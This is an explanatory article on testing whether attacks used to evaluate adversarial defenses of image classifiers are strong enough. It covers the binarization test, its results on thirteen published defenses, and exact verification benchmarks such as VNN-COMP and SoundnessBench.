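Separation would also fail if f* gave identical features to every point within the budget. Such a model would be perfectly robust with any last layer, so the test can't be applied to an ideal defense. This limitation is mostly theoretical, since even very small differences in the features can be enough for a linear layer to separate the points. The new layer may therefore depend on differences that the original layer ignored, which matters when interpreting a result.

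### Setting the difficulty

That an adversarial example exists doesn't say how hard it is to find. If half of all permitted perturbations fool h, any attack will pass. If only a tiny region around the planted point does, a good attack may fail. The evaluator can adjust the difficulty with several settings:

| Setting | Usual value in the experiments | Effect on the test |
|---|---|---|
| N_i, number of inner points | 999 | More points make it harder |
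| N_b, number of boundary points | 1 | More points make it easier |
| ξ, outer limit of the inner points | 0.95 | A lower value widens the gap and makes the sets easier to separate |
| κ, position of the decision boundary | 0.999 | A higher value makes it harder |
| Location of the boundary points | Corners of the permitted region | Corners make it harder |

With more inner points, h has to classify more places around the image correctly, which leaves less room for adversarial examples. Each additional boundary point, however, is another adversarial example to find. At a budget of 8/255, a ξ of 0.95 keeps the inner points within 7.6/255 of the original.

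The setting κ is needed because many different linear layers separate the same two sets perfectly. Suppose the layer combines the features into a single score and puts an image in class 1 if the score exceeds a threshold. The highest-scoring inner point has a score of 2.0 and the planted point has 3.0. Any threshold between the two classifies every training point correctly. At 2.1, a perturbation needs to go only a tenth of the way from the inner point's score to the planted point's. At 2.999 it has to go almost all the way. The evaluator moves the threshold by changing the layer's bias, a constant added to the score:

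threshold = s_inner + κ (s_planted − s_inner)

With κ = 0.999, the threshold in the example is 2.999.

The paper describes κ in two contradictory ways. It defines κ as the distance from the decision boundary to the boundary sample, relative to the distance between that sample and the nearest inner one. By that definition, a κ of 0.999 would put the decision boundary right next to the inner points, which would be the easiest setting. But the paper also states that a larger κ puts the decision boundary closer to the boundary sample. This must be the intended meaning, since the researchers chose 0.999 to make the test hard, and the formula above follows it. The appendix has a similar slip, giving the gap of 0.05 as η and a value of 1.75 as ξ, although ξ is supposed to be below 1.

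Under the ℓ∞ norm, the permitted region is a box, and at each corner every pixel value has changed by the maximum amount allowed. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so the box has 2³⁰⁷² corners, and random sampling will essentially never hit the one where the adversarial example is planted.

A random attacker can still succeed, because the new layer may not have learned anything specific to that corner. The inner points are spread evenly through a slightly smaller box, so their values typically move by about 4.4 steps on the 0–255 scale, compared with 8 steps at a corner. A layer that had only learned to detect stronger noise could separate the two sets, and then nearly any corner would fool it. Something like this seems to happen in practice, as Zimmermann and colleagues found that R-ASR rose significantly when they drew half of the random perturbations from the corners, which they considered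 a more realistic measure of difficulty.

In principle, the random attacker gets about as many tries as the real attack makes queries, so it would get 20 against a PGD attack with 20 steps. In the experiments it always got 400, 200 from inside the box and 200 from its corners. That is more than enough when the attack under test takes 20 or 75 steps. It would be too few for a gradient-free attack that makes thousands of queries, and the test would look harder than it is.

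### Choosing a setting and reading the result

Zimmermann and colleagues recommend starting with the hardest setting because they consider overestimating an attack more dangerous than underestimating it. In an earlier version of the paper, they recommended the hardest setting that is still computationally feasible. The evaluator then makes the test gradually easier until the attack succeeds on almost every image. In their own experiments, the passing score was 0.95. If the attack doesn't reach the passing score at any setting, it fails the test. If it does, the evaluator compares its ASR with the R-ASR at the same setting.

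Suppose the attack reaches an ASR of 0.98 at a setting where the R-ASR is 0.10. With 512 images, as in the experiments, the attack succeeds on about 502 and random perturbations succeed on about 51. This pass is informative because luck can explain hardly any of the attack's success. The attack evidently followed the model's gradients, or whatever else guides its search, to the planted examples.

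Now suppose the ASR is 0.80 and the R-ASR is 0.78. The ASR is below 0.95, and the attack beats random sampling on only about ten of 512 images, which could easily be chance. If it succeeded wherever random perturbations did, it gained only 2 of the remaining 22 percentage points, or 9%, compared with 88 of 90, or 98%, in the first case. The ASR of 0.80 is therefore no evidence that the attack works, though it would look respectable on its own. A harder setting would be more useful, since it might lower the R-ASR and show whether the attack can do anything that random sampling can't. An easier setting wouldn't help, because the R-ASR would rise as well.

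The weakness of this procedure is that the evaluator adjusts the test to suit the attack. Evaluators who want their attack to pass can keep lowering the difficulty until it does. The R-ASR is the only safeguard against this, so a score reported without one is close to meaningless. The paper says that the ASR should be "substantially higher" than the R-ASR but doesn't say by how much. Readers should also want to know which settings the evaluator tried before the reported one.

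### Three attacks of known strength

One experiment compares weak and strong attacks as the test gets harder. It uses a defense by Mustafa and colleagues (2019), which trains a network to keep the features of different classes far apart. On the real defense, the PGD attack from the original evaluation left 32.32% robust accuracy. APGD left 8.16%, and FAB, another attack in AutoAttack, left 0.71%. FAB should therefore do best on the test.

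Zimmermann and colleagues ran PGD, APGD and FAB on the binarized model while moving the decision boundary closer to the planted point. As the boundary moved, the random attacker, PGD and APGD succeeded less often, while FAB still found an adversarial example for every image. An evaluator who used only an easy setting could have missed the difference between the attacks, even though one of them left 45 times as much robust accuracy as another.

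FAB's perfect score also shows that the planted example could still be found at the hard settings, so PGD's falling score was due to PGD's weakness. With PGD alone, the falling score could also have meant that the example had become too hard for any attack to find. This is a good reason to include a second, different attack whenever the test is run at high difficulty. For a new defense, though, no attack may be known to work, and then an evaluator who sees a low score can't easily tell which explanation is right.

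APGD had already reduced the defense's robust accuracy to 8.16%, which is enough to refute the original claim of robustness, but its score on the binarization test still dropped. So a low score at a high difficulty is a sign that a better attack exists, but the measured robust accuracy may be only a few percentage points too high.

### Defenses that reject suspicious inputs

If a defense includes a detector, the planted example has to fool the classifier and get past the detector. The test has two versions for this purpose, regular and inverted.

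In the regular test, the evaluator draws boundary points at random and throws away any that the detector rejects, until one gets through. The detector itself stays as it was, since retuning it could be difficult and would change the defense. The rest of the construction is the same, so there is certainly an undetected adversarial example within the budget. (The paper's pseudo-code has this backwards. It defines a detector that returns 1 for a rejected image and then keeps the points for which it returns 1.)

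Some attacks on detectors also need a model to imitate. A feature-matching attack takes an ordinary image from another class and pushes the features of the attacked image towards it, because the detector is unlikely to reject something that looks ordinary inside the network. The two-class problem has no ordinary images of class 1, so the evaluator supplies substitutes:

X_r = {N_r random points x̂ with d(x_c, x̂) = ηε}, where η > 1

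These points must also get past the detector, and the new layer must assign them to class 1. The attack can imitate them but can't return them as its result, because they lie outside the budget. In the experiments η was evidently 1.75, so with a budget of 8/255 the points are 14/255 from the original image.

An attack that targets only the classifier and ignores the detector can still pass the regular test. The detector's designers tuned it to recognize attacks on the original ten-class problem, and it may rarely flag attacks on the two-class one.

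In the inverted test, the attacker looks for an image that fools the classifier and that the detector rejects. The evaluator keeps only boundary points that the detector rejects and reverses the detector's decision, leaving everything else the same. An attack that can control the detector's response should also be able to make it reject an image.

An attack has to pass both tests because one that ignores the detector can't score high on both. Suppose such an attack always fools the two-class model, and the detector rejects 3% of the images it produces. The attack will score about 97% on the regular test and 3% on the inverted one. If the detector rejects 60%, the scores will be about 40% and 60%. The two scores add up to roughly 100%, so at least one has to be about 50% or lower. The sum may not be exact because each test plants its own points and trains its own layer. In one of the thirteen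 evaluations, the attack targeted only the classifier and scored 26% and 63%. Zimmermann and colleagues report the lower of the two scores for each defense that uses a detector.

Passing both tests doesn't prove that an attack can evade the detector on the real defense. Avoiding rejection may be easy in the regular test because the detector rarely rejects inputs, and triggering rejection may be easy in the inverted test because most detectors react to heavily optimized perturbations. An attack with only crude control over the detector could therefore pass both tests but fail on the original problem, where it has to change the label from cat to dog and avoid rejection at the same time.

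The inverted test also requires boundary points that the detector rejects. Zimmermann and colleagues reason that a detector that is at all robust must reject some adversarial examples. But it might reject only those produced by an attack. If it never rejects random noise, redrawing points at random will never find a rejected one, and the evaluator will need another source of rejected images.

### Other kinds of last layer

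The construction above assumes a linear last layer. If a defense makes its decisions differently, the replacement should use the same mechanism as the defense, because that mechanism may help defeat the attack. Two of the thirteen defenses needed this adaptation.

One of them, by Verma and Swami, combines the outputs of several last layers. Its binarized version has an ensemble of two-class layers that all learn to separate the same inner and boundary points. The other, by Pang and colleagues, has a fixed "prototype" for each class, a point that images of that class should map to, and it classifies an image by the nearest prototype. For the test, the researchers assigned one prototype to the inner points and another to the boundary points. They kept the nearest-prototype rule and retrained the linear layer that maps features to prototypes.

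A k-nearest-neighbors classifier has no last layer to train. It stores labeled examples and gives a new image the majority label among the k most similar ones. Zimmermann and colleagues think the test could be adapted to such classifiers, though they didn't do it. The obvious approach would be to store the inner and boundary points as the labeled examples. With k = 5, the evaluator would need at least three boundary points close together, because four inner points would outvote a single boundary point even at its own location. The extra boundary points would make the test easier.

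The test is even harder to adapt to generative classifiers. A generative classifier learns what images of each class look like, computes how probable a given image is under each class, and picks the class with the highest probability. Its knowledge of each class is spread throughout the model, so there is no small final part to replace. One could train new generative models of the inner and boundary points, but the result would share little with the defense under test. Zimmermann and colleagues first called the adaptation "not possible" for such designs, and later "harder or impossible".

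"Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations" doesn't claim that its test covers every defense, and it advises designers to develop their own active tests to match their claims. The advice is reasonable, but it means the tests are designed by the people who gain the most if they are easy to pass.

### From a failed test to a distrusted evaluation

A failed test shows directly that the attack misses adversarial examples on h. The evaluator wants to know how much the attack's failure on the original model f is worth, and Bayes' rule gives an answer for a single image. Let p be the probability, before the attack, that the image has no adversarial example within the budget. Let q be the probability that the attack fails even though one exists. If the attack fails, the probability that the image really has none is

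p / (p + (1 − p) q)

Suppose p is 50%. If the attack scored 0.98 on the binarization test, one might estimate q at 0.02, and the probability rises to 98%. With the lowest score discussed in the paper's text, 0.04, the estimate of q would be 0.96 and the probability rises to only 51%, so the evaluation has provided almost no information. The probability never drops below the initial 50%, so a failed test is a reason to distrust the evaluation but isn't evidence against the defense.

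A later defense, Ensemble Everything Everywhere, classifies several noisy copies of an image at different resolutions and combines predictions from several layers of the network with an unusual voting rule, CrossMax. Its designers reported high robustness under AutoAttack. They also noted that attacks with no limit on perturbation size produced images that looked like the target class, which is often a sign of a robust model. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) ran the original evaluation code on a binarized version of the model, and the evaluation passed the test only 60% of the time.

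They concluded that the original attack was too weak and built a better one. When plotted, the loss surface was full of spikes, but it became much smoother when they switched off the model's randomness, so they applied EoT. They also replaced CrossMax with a simple mean while generating the adversarial examples, then tested those examples on the full defense. Robust accuracy fell from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100. The test result had shown that a better attack was worth looking for, but not where the fault was or how large the drop would be.

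### Where the inference can fail

The step from h to f assumes that the attack misses real adversarial examples as often as it misses the planted ones used to estimate q in the formula above. The test can't verify this assumption. On the real model, an adversarial example has to make the original last layer classify a cat as a dog. On the binarized model, it only has to resemble one particular pattern of noise closely enough that the evaluator's newly trained layer classifies the two the same way. Both problems use the same feature extractor, but that doesn't guarantee that they are equally difficult.

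Zhang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model had 88.9% accuracy without an attack, 61.8% under AutoAttack and 10.9% under the best combination of their own attacks. So at least 78% of the images were correctly classified but had adversarial examples, and AutoAttack found them for 35% of those images. The figure for CIFAR-100 is 32%. These are rough estimates from 100 images and a randomized model, but they are well below the 60% that the original evaluation scored on planted examples. The planted examples seem to have been easier to find than the real ones. With a somewhat easier test, the original evaluation might have passed.

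The gap can be much wider with a different planting method. Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, planted mislabeled images in the training data, choosing ones near a decision boundary. On an adversarially trained model, their attack succeeded on 91.10% of these images, compared with 36.82% of ordinary ones.

The test can also fail a strong attack. With κ at 0.999 and a thousand inner points, the region that fools h may be smaller than any an attacker would have to find on the real defense. In four of the thirteen cases, an improved attack that had broken the defense still scored below 0.95. Zimmermann and colleagues suspect that even better attacks exist for these defenses. They are probably right about some of them, but a test that was too hard would have produced the same scores.

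Replacing the last layer can also remove the cause of the original attack's failure. One such cause is saturation, which rescaling the logits addresses. Another is a poor choice of target. In a ten-class model, an attack that always targets the same wrong class may miss adversarial examples for the other eight wrong classes. A two-class model has only one wrong class, so this fault disappears.

Some attacks don't run on two classes without changes. AutoAttack's standard difference-of-logits-ratio loss, for example, needs the same kind of fix here as it did on the two-class ballot readers, so the attack being tested differs slightly from the one that produced the published robustness figure.

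The test also can't detect an attack that exceeds the perturbation budget, unless the evaluator measures the perturbations separately. The first version of the attack by Zhang and colleagues ran in several stages and applied the budget to each stage's starting point instead of to the original image, so the total change could be several times the permitted 8/255. Such an attack would easily find class 1 on a binarized model. Stanislav Fort, who designed the defense, discovered the bug. In the corrected version, one script saves the adversarial examples to disk, and a second checks them against the original images and the original defense.

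## The binarization test on thirteen published defenses

Zimmermann and colleagues ran the test on thirteen defenses published between 2018 and 2021, all of which they describe as peer-reviewed. Every defense had been broken by the end of the study, so the test could be tried on both the attack from each defense's original evaluation, which had overestimated its robustness, and a stronger attack that had broken it. A good test should fail the original attack and pass the stronger one.

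The claimed robustness is under an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 for twelve of the thirteen defenses and 0.01 for the other. Three of the defenses have a detector, which the researchers set to reject 5% of harmless inputs. They changed each evaluation's original code and settings as little as possible, so any fault in the evaluation carried over to the test. An attack passed if it scored at least 0.95 on 512 CIFAR-10 images. The study took about 2,500 GPU hours.

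Eleven of the thirteen original attacks failed, and nine of the thirteen stronger attacks passed.

| Defense | How it works | Original attack | Stronger attack | Robust accuracy, original → stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buckman et al. | Encodes each pixel value as a series of bits | Fail | Pass | – |
| Xiao et al. | Keeps only the largest outputs of each layer (k-winners-take-all) | Fail | Pass | 50.0% → 0.16% |
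| Sarkar et al. | Trains the network with guidance from a teacher | Fail (0.04) | Pass (1.00) | 60.15% → 1% or less |
| Verma and Swami | Combines networks through an error-correcting code | Fail | Pass | 57% → below 5% |
| Pang et al., prototypes | Picks the class with the nearest prototype | Fail | Pass | 24% → below 0.5% |
| Roth et al. | Detector that compares class scores with and without noise | Fail | Pass | 71.4% → 0% (detection rate) |
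| Yang et al. | Detector based on how much each input feature contributes | Fail (0.26) | Pass (0.99) | 99% → below 12% |
| Mustafa et al. | Keeps the features of different classes far apart | Fail | Fail | 32.32% → 0.28% |
| Pang et al., mixup | Blends each image with randomly chosen others | Fail | Fail | About 57% → 43.9% |
| Zhang and Xu | Adversarial interpolation training | Fail | Fail | 68.7% → 36.45% |
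| Shan et al. | Detector that plants "honeypot" weaknesses to attract attacks | Fail | Fail | – |
| Sen et al. | Takes a vote among networks of different numerical precision | Pass (1.00) | Pass | 13.5% → 1.5% |
| Zhang and Wang | Adversarial training based on feature scattering | Pass | Pass | 60.6% → 36.64% |

Zimmermann and colleagues give exact scores for only three defenses and plot the rest, so most rows show only a pass or a fail. They also plot most of the robust accuracies. The figures for Mustafa, Zhang and Xu, and Zhang and Wang come from Croce and Hein (2020), *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, which introduced AutoAttack. Those for Xiao, Verma, Roth, Sen and both of Pang's defenses come from Tramèr and colleagues. These figures come from separate experiments, so they may differ somewhat from the plotted ones. Sen's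 two figures also use different budgets, 0.1 for the original attack and 0.031 for the stronger one.

Zimmermann and colleagues say in their abstract that eleven original evaluations fail the test "while stronger attacks that break these defenses pass it". This is true for only seven of the eleven. They also say on their project page that running the test could have prevented the publication of eleven flawed defenses. That claim goes beyond what the experiment showed, because the defenses' designers would have had to run the test at a hard enough setting, take a failure seriously and then find a better attack. Zimmermann and colleagues also knew in advance that nine of the eleven evaluations were wrong.

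### Two defenses that nobody had broken

The results for Sarkar and Yang are the most convincing, because nobody had shown that these two evaluations were flawed before the test flagged them. The researchers then looked for the fault.

Sarkar's original attack scored 0.04, finding an adversarial example for only about 20 of the 512 images, because the evaluation code mishandled batch normalization. A batch-normalization layer rescales the signals that pass through it using their mean and variance, which it computes from the current batch of images during training. An evaluator should then freeze these statistics so that the model treats an image the same way every time. Sarkar's code left them unfrozen, so the model's behavior changed while the attack was running, and a perturbation that worked against the model at one step could fail at the next.

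Zimmermann and colleagues froze the statistics and raised the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75. The test score rose to 1.00, and robust accuracy fell from 60.15% to 1% or less. They report only the combined effect of the two changes, so it isn't clear how much of the drop came from the longer attack.

None of the six indicators of attack failure checks for unfrozen statistics. The binarization test could still flag this evaluation because it measures only whether the attack succeeds, so nobody needs to have listed the fault beforehand. But a score of 0.04 doesn't identify the cause, which the researchers had to find by reading the code.

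The evaluation of Yang's defense had a simpler problem, an attack that targeted the classifier and ignored the detector. That attack scored 0.26 on the regular test and 0.63 on the inverted one. The researchers built a new version of PGD that also uses feature matching to get past the detector. It scored 0.99 and cut robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

A careful reader could have criticized Yang's evaluation without running anything, because an attack that ignores half of a defense is obviously weak. The fault in Sarkar's evaluation was much harder to find that way, so it is better evidence of what the test adds to ordinary reviewing.

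### A correct attack with the wrong label

Sen's defense takes a majority vote among three networks, one with full numerical precision and two with very low-precision weights and activations. The attack used in its original evaluation got a perfect score on the binarization test, yet the evaluation was wrong.

An untargeted attack should push an image away from its true label. Sen's evaluation instead gave the attack the model's predicted label. The two labels are the same when the model classifies the image correctly. But if the model mistakes a cat for a dog, the attack pushes the image away from "dog" and may correct the mistake by moving it to "cat". The evaluation then counts the image as robust.

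Suppose a model classifies 80 of 100 images correctly, and the attack changes the predicted label of every image. All 80 correct predictions become wrong. If 12 of the 20 wrong predictions become correct, the measured robust accuracy is 12%, although the true figure is zero.

The binarization test can't detect this fault because its two-class model classifies every test image correctly by construction, so the predicted label is always the true one. Zimmermann and colleagues compare the fault to an integration bug in software, where a component works on its own and passes its unit test, but another part of the program calls it with the wrong arguments.

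The comparison is fair, but it means that a pass is evidence only about the attack algorithm and its settings, not about the code that selects the images, supplies the labels and counts the results. A much simpler check would have worked here: comparing the results with and without the attack, image by image. An attacker can always leave an image unchanged, so an image that the model gets wrong without an attack should never count as correct under one.

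Tramèr and colleagues had already broken this defense without mentioning the label problem. They averaged the class probabilities of the three networks and ran 100 steps of PGD on the average. This loss doesn't quite match a majority vote, because an attacker needs to fool only two of the three networks. The attack still reduced accuracy to 1.5%.

### A test that stayed too easy

The original attack on Zhang and Wang's defense passed the test for a different reason. Random perturbations succeeded on more than 75% of the binarized models, and the researchers couldn't lower that rate, so an attack could pass by outperforming random sampling on less than a quarter of the images.

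They suggest that many more inner points might make the test hard enough, but their appendix shows they had already used 9,999 for this defense, ten times the usual number. The random attacker gets 400 tries per image, so the region that fools the model doesn't have to be large. If every image were equally easy, about one success in 290 random draws would give an R-ASR of 0.75.

One could reasonably call this result inconclusive instead of a pass, but the paper counts it as an error of the test, which makes the test look worse.

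A harder test might still have missed part of the problem, because the binarization test can't detect a poor choice of target class. When Croce and Hein attacked the real defense, APGD with the cross-entropy loss left 64.42% accuracy, making it weaker than the original attack, which left 60.6%. Switching to the DLR loss lowered accuracy to 48.96%, and targeting nine wrong classes in turn lowered it to 37.29%. So a good part of the improvement came from trying different target classes.

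Zhang and Xu's defense is a useful comparison because the real attacks gave almost the same results on it. Cross-entropy left 71.40% accuracy, DLR left 49.40% and the targeted version left 37.54%. Both original evaluations overstated robust accuracy by 24 to 33 percentage points, and AutoAttack put both defenses between 36% and 37%. Yet the test flagged one evaluation and passed the other. Whether the test detects a flaw evidently depends on how hard the evaluator can make the two-class problem for that particular network, which can't be determined from the defense's description.

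### Stronger attacks that also failed

Four of the stronger attacks broke the defenses they targeted but scored below 0.95, though higher than the original attacks. Either better attacks exist, as Zimmermann and colleagues suspect, or the test was too hard. The evidence for each explanation differs between the four defenses.

The researchers seem to be right about Mustafa's defense. They say only that the stronger attack came from AutoAttack's collection, but it was presumably APGD, since FAB scored 1.00 on this defense in the earlier difficulty experiment. So a better attack did exist, and it passed the test. But APGD had already reduced accuracy to about 8%, so the failure was a correct warning about a small error.

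Tramèr and colleagues built a stronger attack on Pang's mixup defense by running 50 steps of PGD through the complete blending procedure, which lowered robust accuracy to 43.9%. They thought more steps or repetitions would probably lower it further, but the procedure was too slow for more experiments. The underlying network has 42.5% robust accuracy without the defense, so the attack had already removed nearly all of the claimed benefit.

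The test may also be at fault in this case. The defense blends each input with randomly chosen images, with the input contributing 60% and the other image 40%. The researchers had to skip some images for this defense, and its randomness can also make a planted example change class from one run to the next. For some of the misses, there may have been no stable adversarial example to find.

For Zhang and Xu's defense, the test looks harder than the real task, even though the researchers planted ten adversarial examples per image here instead of one, which should have made it easier. On the real task, targeted APGD left 37.54% robust accuracy and FAB, which searches quite differently, left 38.99%. Adding cross-entropy APGD and Square lowered the figure only to 36.45%. If one attack were missing a large share of the adversarial examples, another would probably have found more of them. This isn't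 proof, because two gradient-based attacks can miss the same examples. The strongest attacks on the real defense also succeeded in large part because they tried nine target classes, which doesn't help against a two-class model.

The test gives the least information about Shan's honeypot defense. The defense plants adversarial examples that are meant to attract attacks and make them detectable. The stronger attack, from a 2021 paper on evading detectors, broke the defense, but Zimmermann and colleagues say its imperfect score may mean there is a better, undiscovered attack. They report only the lower of the regular and inverted scores, so a reader can't tell whether the attack had trouble avoiding the detector or triggering it, and only trouble avoiding it would matter to a real attacker.

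The stronger attacks on the defenses by Xiao, Sarkar, Sen, Verma and Pang (prototypes) reduced accuracy to below 5%, and all of them passed the test at the usual hard settings, with one planted example and a decision boundary right next to it. This is some evidence that the settings aren't too hard in general for an attack that works.

But these defenses turned out to have almost no robustness. The mixup defense and Zhang and Xu's defense, by contrast, kept more than a third of their accuracy under the strongest attacks reported here, and both involve some form of adversarial training. The test may become harder than the real task when a network is partly robust. Such a network is trained so that small changes to the image have little effect on its answer, which probably leaves only faint differences for the new last layer to use. Four cases are too few to settle this, and one of them, Mustafa's,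 is evidence against it.

### No robust defense among the thirteen

The study can't be used to estimate a false-alarm rate for original evaluations, because none of the thirteen was sound. The appendix doesn't add a robust defense either. A test that marked every attack as failing would have flagged all thirteen, two more than the binarization test did.

The stronger attacks partly make up for this. Nine of the thirteen passed, so the test doesn't fail everything. The false-alarm rate among these attacks is between zero, if better attacks exist in all four failed cases, and 4 in 13, if all four failures were false alarms. On the evidence above, Mustafa's case is probably a correct warning and Zhang and Xu's is probably a false alarm. Neither figure would carry over directly to ordinary evaluations, because the researchers chose attacks that had already broken a defense.

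An adversarially trained network would have been an obvious control. Zimmermann and colleagues write that adversarial training and its variants are the only general-purpose defenses that have held up. Croce and Hein measured the robust accuracy of an adversarially trained network by Mądry's group at 44.04%, compared with 47.04% in the original report. That three-point error is small next to the errors in the table. Running the original evaluation through the binarization test would have shown whether an attack nearly as good as any known can pass on a robust network. Pintor and colleagues did include an adversarially trained network when they tried out their indicators.

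The missing control matters most to designers whose defense works. Their attack will fail on most images, and they would run the test to show that the attack isn't failing because it is too weak. If the test is unusually hard to pass on robust networks, their attack may fail it too, and they could not distinguish their case from Sarkar's.

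## Other tests with a known answer

The binarization test gets its known answer by rebuilding part of the defense. An evaluator can also get known answers from models that somebody has already broken, or from networks small enough for a computer to determine exactly whether adversarial examples exist. When neither is available, the best result from many attacks can serve as an estimate of the answer.

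### Models known to be broken

It is easy to write an attack that would fail against every model. The 2019 checklist by Carlini and colleagues therefore recommends testing a new attack first on a defense that others have already broken, or on a model built to be insecure. If the attack fails there, the attack is at fault, because these models are known to have adversarial examples.

Other items on the checklist apply the same idea to the defense being tested. The evaluator can remove the protective parts of the defense, keep any changes made for other reasons, and attack the resulting model. If it still looks robust, something not intended as protection is probably obstructing the attack. For a randomized defense, the evaluator can fix the random numbers to a single draw. The attack should then succeed, and its success rate should fall as the evaluator gradually restores the randomness.

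These trials catch simple coding errors. If the loss has the wrong sign, for example, the attack pushes images towards the correct label and fails even on an undefended network. But an attack that breaks a model already known to be vulnerable can still fail on a new defense because of a problem the trial didn't reveal, as APGD with the cross-entropy loss did on defensive distillation.

An undefended network is also easy to attack, so even a weak attack can pass a test on one. A broken defense that resembles the new one is a better test, but someone has to judge which similarities matter. The binarization test mostly avoids that judgment because it keeps the new defense's feature extractor.

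### Computing the exact answer

A verifier is a program that tries to prove that a network gives the right label for every input within the budget. If f_y is the network's score for the correct class and f_i its score for another class, the verifier has to prove that

f_y(x′) − f_i(x′) > 0 for every i ≠ y and every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε

Given enough time, a complete verifier either proves the model robust on an image or finds an adversarial example. Running it on every test image gives the true robust accuracy instead of an upper bound.

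The same method can find the nearest adversarial example. *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (Carlini, Katz and colleagues, 2017) did this using formal verification. According to the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), the method uses a verification algorithm called Reluplex to check whether any input within a given radius fools the network. It then shrinks the radius until Reluplex finds no such input, and the last adversarial example found is the nearest one.

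This gives an absolute measure of an attack's error. Suppose the smallest perturbation an attack finds is 0.06, but the verifier finds an adversarial example at 0.05 and proves that none is closer. The attack has overstated the distance by 20%. Exact distances can also show that a defense works. The 2017 paper proved that adversarial training increased the distortion an attacker needs by a factor of 4.2. An attack alone could not have ruled out that the defense had only made adversarial examples harder to find.

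A yearly competition for verifiers provides more recent exact answers. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that two verifiers settled all 1,080 questions about a pair of small text classifiers. There were counterexamples in 662 cases and none in the other 418. SobolBox, a tool based on quasi-random sampling, found 203 of the 662 in the 20 seconds allowed for each. Without the exact answers, its 459 misses would have been indistinguishable from the 418 cases with no counterexample.

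PGD does better on a benchmark of small vision transformers, a type of image classifier. The benchmark consists of 200 cases in which PGD, with 100 steps and 1,000 restarts, found no adversarial example at a budget of 1/255. It excludes cases that a quick proof could settle. The competition's winner, α,β-CROWN, proved that 123 of the 200 have no adversarial example, and no verifier found one for the other 77. So PGD was right in every case that α,β-CROWN settled. This is limited evidence of PGD's reliability, because verifiers often search for counterexamples with attacks like PGD. Any example that PGD missed would probably be among the unsettled 77.

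### Why exact verification does not scale

Most of these networks use ReLU neurons, which output zero if their input is negative and otherwise pass it on unchanged. Once a verifier has determined which neurons output zero, the network is linear and easy to check. But 30 undetermined neurons allow up to 2³⁰ combinations, more than a billion.

Modern verifiers compute guaranteed limits on the network's outputs over a whole region of inputs. If the limits are too loose to settle the question, the verifier splits the problem in two, for instance by assuming first that a neuron is on and then that it is off, and computes tighter limits for each half. This can rule out many combinations of neuron states at once, but the number of splits can still grow exponentially.

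A verifier that is fast on every network is unlikely to exist. One of the competition's benchmarks, SAT ReLU, turns 3-SAT logical formulas into networks with a single hidden layer. Each network has a counterexample exactly when some assignment of true and false satisfies its formula. A verifier that was always fast would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly, which would prove that P = NP.

The number of parameters is a poor guide to what verifiers can handle:

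| Network | Parameters | Cases settled by α,β-CROWN in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Small text classifiers | 4,000 | 1,080 of 1,080 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 of 200 |
| ResNets for CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 160 of 200 |
| VGG-16 for ImageNet | 138 million | 18 of 18 |

Some of the 18 VGG-16 cases let the attacker change only one pixel, although VGG-16 is by far the largest network here. The transformers are very small, but the attacker can change every pixel and their layers are harder to bound.

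Training can also make proofs easier, and one benchmark uses networks trained for this purpose. For one CIFAR-10 network with a budget of 8/255, α,β-CROWN proved robustness for 35.49% of the test images and ran out of time on 1.34%, so the true robust accuracy is between 35.49% and 36.83%. If an attack left 40% of the images correctly classified, it must have missed adversarial examples for at least 3%. For a wider network with a budget of 2/255, the range is 60.28% to 74.61%, which would expose only a very poor attack.

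The verifier had 1,000 seconds per image. Across the six networks in this benchmark it timed out 2,994 times, or about five weeks of computing with no answer. Making these networks provable also lowered their accuracy. The first one classifies only 57.19% of unaltered images correctly.

Even an exact answer may not quite hold for the network as it runs, because proofs usually assume exact arithmetic while the network uses rounded numbers. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that slightly exceeded the input limits, so one verifier could prove a property while another refuted it, and both could count as correct. In 2026 the organizers required counterexamples to stay strictly within the input limits, but still tolerated differences of up to 0.0001 in the outputs.

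### SoundnessBench: planting counterexamples for verifiers

Verifiers can have bugs too, and a false proof is hard to expose if nobody can find a counterexample. In 2023 the team behind the Marabou verifier reported proofs for every case in the vision-transformer benchmark, but these turned out to be unsound. In 2026 another verifier, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 cases, compared with 123 for the winner. No counterexample contradicts these proofs, but ten of ACT's answers on other benchmarks were counted as incorrect, so there is reason to doubt the proofs.

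Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, test verifiers on networks with planted counterexamples. They build each network as follows:

1. Draw 20 random inputs, each with between 10 and 75 values, and give each a random label from two classes.
2. For ten of them, choose a random perturbation that changes every value by 98–100% of the budget. This is the planted counterexample. The other ten inputs are decoys, so that developers can't assume every case has one.
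3. Train the whole network for 5,000 epochs to misclassify the planted points and to resist PGD everywhere else.
4. Attack the finished network with AutoAttack and with PGD, using 5,000 steps and 1,000 restarts. Discard every case in which an attack finds a counterexample.

The two training goals conflict, since adversarial training tends to remove the kind of mistake the researchers want to plant. A confident mistake is easier to find, so they stop training the model toward the wrong class once its score leads by 0.01. They also train on the last 300 perturbations PGD produced for each input, not only the newest. When they used only the newest in a set of trials, no counterexample stayed hidden.

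In the two networks measured, the planted counterexamples were on average 0.00026 and 0.00073 away from an input that the network classifies correctly. The budgets were 0.5 and 0.2, so the mistakes occupy a very thin region. Across 26 networks with nine architectures, 206 of the 260 planted counterexamples stayed hidden.

Three of the established verifiers gave false proofs. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT each wrongly certified ten of the 206 cases as robust, all in networks with average pooling. Average pooling replaces each small block of values with its mean, and both verifiers used a library written as if these blocks never overlapped. The library's developers fixed the bug after Zhou's group sent them the test cases. The 2023 version of Marabou gave 29 false proofs, and the cause is still unknown.

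The false proofs came from only five of the 26 networks, so finding these bugs depended on including the right architectures. The benchmark can also miss serious errors. When the researchers deliberately made two verifiers shrink their bounds, tests on four networks detected the fault only once the shrinkage reached between 26% and 50%. Smaller errors probably went undetected because the bounds were still too loose for the verifiers to claim a proof.

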